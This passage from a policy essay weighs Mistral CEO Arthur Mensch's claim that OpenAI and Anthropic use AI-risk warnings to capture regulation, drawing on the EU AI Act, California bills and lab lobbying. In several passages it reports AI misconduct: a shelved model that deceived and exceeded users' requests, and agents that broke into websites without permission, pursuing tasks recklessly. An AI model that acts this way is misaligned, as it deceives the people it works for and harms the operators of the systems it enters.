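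Hacker's ban would have done what Mensch fears, but it did not become law. The Act allows open releases at any size and requires developers to manage the risks. They can do much of that work before release. Mistral let cybersecurity companies and state authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before it published the weights, a delay that a company of its size can bear. Premise 3 is strongest for recall and monitoring, because an exemption for small firms would not help an open developer that has outgrown it.

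### Coordination under an antitrust waiver

Kersting objected that Amodei's plan, with its antitrust waiver, would let a few large companies decide what counts as "dangerous" and choose the inspectors while being exempt from competition law. "That is no longer genuine regulation," he said.

Under the AI Act, if Mistral disputes the classification of a model, the Commission must hear the company, show it the file and give reasons for the decision. A company that fails a standard written by its competitors has these rights only if the competitors grant them.

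A narrower waiver would answer most of Kersting's objection. It could let labs share information about attacks and dangerous capabilities but not agree on how fast to improve their models. A public body could pick the inspectors, and any developer could join on equal terms. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar distinction when he rejected a slowdown but endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies. A broad waiver would fit Mensch's charge much better than anything in the AI Act does, because its beneficiaries would write the terms.

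### Moving the duties to application makers

Rules on applications, which Mensch proposes instead, also have fixed costs, and these would fall on many more companies. Hacker argued that leaving models out of the law moves the burden to the businesses that deploy them, and that it is better to correct an error once in the model than a thousand times in its applications. If a thousand companies each spent €10,000 checking for the same flaw, they would spend €10 million in total, while the developer might have fixed it for €1 million.

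Many of those companies are small. In 2023 the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, supported requirements on foundation models while Mistral was complaining about the burden. A rule that is expensive for a small developer can save money for the many more small firms that build on other people's models. Premise 3 is therefore about competition between model developers, and it does not show that model-level rules are bad for small companies in general.

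Mensch answers that application makers would pass the pressure on to model developers. This works only if customers can evaluate a model and decline to use it. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to put all the burdens on application developers, partly because model providers often have more bargaining power when negotiating contracts. A start-up that pays to use a closed model cannot inspect its weights or training data, and is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to change its terms.

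Open weights are a good reply to part of this, because a customer who has the model can run any test without the supplier's permission. But the customer still can't see the training data, which Mistral also keeps private. The Act's basic tier requires developers to tell customers what a model can do, where it fails, and some information about its training data. Mensch's mechanism would probably work better with that duty in place.

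### Concentration and Mistral's own record

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence of how a costly European rule affects competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked which outside technology suppliers websites used before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Websites used fewer suppliers afterwards and were more likely to drop small ones. The market became more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The rise in concentration had faded across the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely.

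The study partly supports Mensch. It shows that a law can help big companies because cautious customers choose them, even if small companies can afford to comply. But the companies it studied supplied website tools, and a European bank choosing an AI model has different worries. The bank may well see Mistral, which runs its models in Europe under European law, as the cautious choice.

Mistral's own record under the Act is mixed. In July 2025, four months after Mensch called the rules workable, the company joined Airbus and ASML in an open letter asking for a two-year pause (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025). The letter concerned the whole Act, and its best-known signatories were an aircraft maker and a maker of chip-making machines, so it is poor evidence about the model rules. Within a month Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign the code of practice,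 according to Kroet (2025). Meta, a far larger company, refused, saying the code restricted innovation. Signing reduces paperwork, which may matter more to Mistral than to Meta.

Mistral then trained its largest model with the Act's duties in force and released the weights on 29 October 2026. The Commission had gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market almost three months earlier, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Act has not stopped Mistral from building or publishing large models. But Mistral is the best-funded developer of its kind in Europe, and its success doesn't show how many smaller companies decided not to try.

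Enforcement has also barely begun. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Act's practical burden on an open-weight challenger will depend on which answers the AI Office accepts, above all about how a company should manage the risks of a model it no longer controls.

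## Whether risk warnings serve the labs' commercial interests

OpenAI and Anthropic might want rules on AI models for reasons other than hurting Mistral, even if every such rule did hurt it. Outsiders have to infer the two companies' motives from their conduct. A lab would look insincere if it called for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, or if it backed a rule written to spare itself and burden its competitors. A lab that gives up money because of a danger probably believes in the danger, and the more it gives up, the stronger the evidence.

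Premise 2, that the labs use extreme risks to argue for rules on models, is true. Altman did so before the Senate in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, cites cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and then outlines a US law. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, slow frontier development, and set a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The speed limit would affect the leading labs first, because they are closest to having AI that can improve itself without people.

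### Share offerings and the timing of the appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for share offerings by mid-September, each hoping for a valuation near $1 trillion. AFP reported that some people in the industry therefore accused them of seeking publicity, since a warning that a product could threaten humanity also implies that the product is powerful. But the labs were asking to be slowed down, and slower growth would make a trillion-dollar valuation harder to justify. Investors would pay more for a company whose competitors faced high barriers, so the offerings give the labs a motive for regulatory capture, though they don't show that either lab acted on it.

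Altman used safety to explain a decision that already had a financial explanation. He told Fortune in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment". In the same interview, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), he said that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable. But the 2027 listing date had been public since June, when the reported reason was that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. This doesn't make the safety explanation untrue, as Stan (2026) points out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, but it does make the delay poor evidence that OpenAI sacrificed its commercial interests for safety.

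The appeals came in September, the same month as Mistral's €3 billion funding round, and several technology investors accused Anthropic of trying to lock in its lead. But there was another reason for the timing. Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". In July, employees of the leading labs had also signed an open letter about being able to slow development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records OpenAI's response that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress.

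The warnings began years before Mistral was founded in 2023. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, and Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence. Neither can have begun warning people in order to hold back Mistral, but they may still have found a commercial use for the warnings later.

Mensch's suspicion is older than the September appeals too. In a profile from spring 2024, DT Next's *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*, he blamed "a fear-mongering lobby" that included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He said they wanted rules that would squash their rivals. The accusation about motive therefore goes back at least to 2024, and what changed in 2026 was that he aimed it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and the other two had invested in Anthropic. (Microsoft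 had also just bought a small stake in Mistral.)

### Officials and competitors who share the suspicion

Constantin reported that David Sacks, now co-chair of the US President's council of science and technology advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. In France, finance minister Roland Lescure said of the labs that he could "clearly see their self-interest" in making everyone behind them slow down. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy company Proton, called the American labs' appeals "totally self-serving" and said the labs wanted to preserve dependence on their services.

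None of these people offered evidence of the labs' intentions. Like Mensch, they inferred a motive from who would benefit, and some of them have interests of their own. Lescure's government has lobbied EU policymakers on Mistral's behalf. Proton sells itself as a European alternative to American technology companies, so Auphan's remark would also be self-serving by his own standard.

Sacks's wording is also weaker than Mensch's, because a motive that isn't "purely altruistic" could still be mostly altruistic. Few people would expect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to ignore its shareholders' interests when it proposes a law.

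### Lobbying for weaker rules

The best evidence of the labs' motives should be what they ask for in private. In June 2023 TIME reported, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the draft AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. In seeking lighter rules, OpenAI took much the same position that Mensch would take a year later.

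In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers. The bill applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so it would have spared almost every start-up. Supporting it made sense for a lab that feared catastrophe, but not for one that wanted to burden small competitors. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. That position fits Altman's testimony, but it was also convenient because Congress was not passing any such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

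Anthropic, one of the labs Mensch accuses, later supported SB 53, a narrower California law from 2025. Its threshold is also 10^26 training operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mistral's largest model, Large 4, is almost certainly too small to be covered, because the chips used to train it would have had to run at about twice their theoretical peak to reach 10^26 operations in two months.

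In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web.

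The override is awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei campaigned in 2025 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In November, after the leak, he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's private proposal was less demanding than its public tone suggested, whether the exceptions implied by "most areas" cover what the draft did or Anthropic changed its position because people had read the draft.

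The leaked bill raises doubts about Anthropic's candour but gives little support to premise 4. Mensch accuses the labs of using regulation to keep competitors from catching up. A court hearing before the government can block a model would protect Mistral as much as Anthropic, and replacing several state laws with one federal law would save a small company proportionally more. Lobbying for weaker rules might still count as capture if the term covers any use of influence to serve oneself at the public's expense. A lab could ask loudly for regulation, help to write a mild law and then cite that law whenever anyone proposed a stricter one.

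A dispute over open-weight models in July 2026 provides better support. Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions that the Trump administration was considering. OpenAI and Google signed only days later, after their absence had drawn press coverage, and Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argues that the company opposes a ban in name but wants to prohibit whatever makes such models good. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions would hurt its competitors but not Anthropic itself. Its position fits the pattern Mensch describes, but one would also expect it from a company that sincerely thinks nobody should publish a dangerous model that can't be recalled.

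### What the labs have given up

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so it gave up a product customers would have paid for.

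Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). An agent that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and a company unconcerned about extinction might cancel it for fear of lawsuits. The cancellation is decent evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but weaker evidence about what its leaders believe.

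Anthropic's delay looks more like a sacrifice for its stated beliefs. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and security for the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

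Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI may develop, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining another model and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

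The estimate measures what the world gains from the delay, not what Anthropic loses. The two are probably related, because many of the abilities that make a model dangerous also make it valuable, so a delay that barely slows the dangerous abilities may barely slow the valuable ones too. Amodei also presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believes in the principles he wants in legislation, so political influence may make up for some of what Anthropic loses. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Anthropic does, finds that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

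### Warnings from people outside the labs

Suppose the labs' motives were entirely commercial. Their warnings would then be weak evidence of danger, but they would not be evidence of safety. Say that someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the extreme risks are serious. A lab with something to gain might issue a warning 90% of the time if they are serious and 60% of the time if they aren't. After hearing it, the listener should raise the estimate to about 14%:

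0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If a scientist with nothing to gain would raise a false alarm only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 33%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a listener who distrusts Altman should look for other witnesses instead of deciding there is no danger.

Many people warn about AI risk without serving the labs' commercial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned of extinction for years and runs no company that competes with Mistral. In October 2026 he published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which is unlikely to help the labs. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

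Others want much tighter restrictions on the labs than the labs themselves propose. The AI Futures Project called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances and limit the scale of training. A halt would preserve the leading labs' advantage, as Mensch might point out, but it would also end the growth that their investors are paying for.

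These witnesses aren't fully independent. Many of them know one another and learned the same arguments, and a nonprofit devoted to AI risk needs donors who worry about it. They could all be wrong, but a wish to protect OpenAI's market share can't explain their warnings. When a lab's warnings roughly match those of its harshest critics, the lab may simply believe them.

### Mistral's view of the danger and the agent incidents

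Mistral's account of the danger has changed. In February 2026 Mensch called the extreme risks "science fiction" and the warnings a distraction. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told French lawmakers in May that current models could orchestrate cyberattacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. He also told them that Mistral's models could find the flaws associated with Anthropic's Mythos. By September Mistral was saying that negligent deployment of agents had already had serious consequences.

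Strictly, these statements are compatible, since a break-in at a website is far less serious than human extinction. Mensch's dismissal of Altman's talk of superintelligence in February is harder to reconcile with remarks made in late May by Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist. Lample said that "AGI or superintelligence" would probably arrive "very soon" and that Europe could "only imagine how bad it is going to be" without access to it. Gizmodo's *Mistral CEO Says the Pope’s Comments Are a Big Problem* compared this reasoning to the American companies' warnings about China, and joked that Europe was catching up in "state-of-the-art fearmongering".

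The incidents behind Mistral's September statement involved both labs that Mensch accuses. In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by Claude models, and by early September it had disclosed a fourth. An internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent got into the Australian website.

Mensch reads the incidents as negligence. In its assessment, Anthropic accepts part of that, saying the models had been told they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Both explanations can be right, because a careful company would have checked the connection, but a well-behaved model would have stopped anyway when the target looked real. Misalignment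 is the bigger problem for Mensch's view of models as neutral tools, because stricter access rights would contain a misaligned model without correcting it.

Anthropic has since accepted scrutiny that a lab hiding its negligence would probably resist. It gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also backed embedded evaluators, although he said it was time "to accelerate". His company profits from the spread of open models, so his opposition to a slowdown is unsurprising. But an OpenAI model had also broken into Hugging Face, which gave him a reason to want outside evaluators in the labs.

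Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have replied to Mensch directly. Amodei's defence of Anthropic's record is addressed to its critics in general.

### The charge turned back on Mistral

Critics accused Mistral of regulatory capture before Mensch made the charge against OpenAI and Anthropic. Cédric O, a former minister, led Mistral's lobbying on the AI Act and was also an adviser to the company and a shareholder. When France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a possible case of "regulatory capture", with governments doing the bidding of those they should govern (Marcus, in *Crisis point in AI?*). Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, said that "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest".

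Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), which quotes Breton, is a more damaging criticism because Open Future supports open-source AI. That July, Open Future had joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in proposing basic duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for models that well-resourced companies deploy at scale. It argued that well-run open projects already publish much of the documentation such a law would require. On this view, the three governments were rejecting a compromise designed to protect open developers, and Mistral was asking for relief that most of those developers didn't need.

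Mistral's lobbying would be capture by deregulation, in which a company uses its influence to prevent a rule from being adopted. It fits the broad definition as well as anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done, and the evidence of influence is unusually direct, since a former minister with shares in Mistral lobbied his former colleagues. Whether this left the public worse off depends, as with the American labs, on how dangerous the models are. Mistral also got less than it wanted, because the final Act contains duties for foundation models.

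O answered that if Mistral became a big technical power, "it's going to be beneficial for all of Europe". This assumes that Mistral's interests are the same as Europe's, which the critics disputed. Mensch instead relied on his argument that the law should regulate uses of AI.

Mistral has continued to benefit from the positions it takes. In July 2026 Mensch warned businesses that closed AI providers keep their data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, wrote that this pitch "ends at Mistral's door". In May Mensch had told the lawmakers that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be nearly impossible to reverse. If Anthropic does lose six weeks while Mistral keeps training, Mistral will have that time to catch up.
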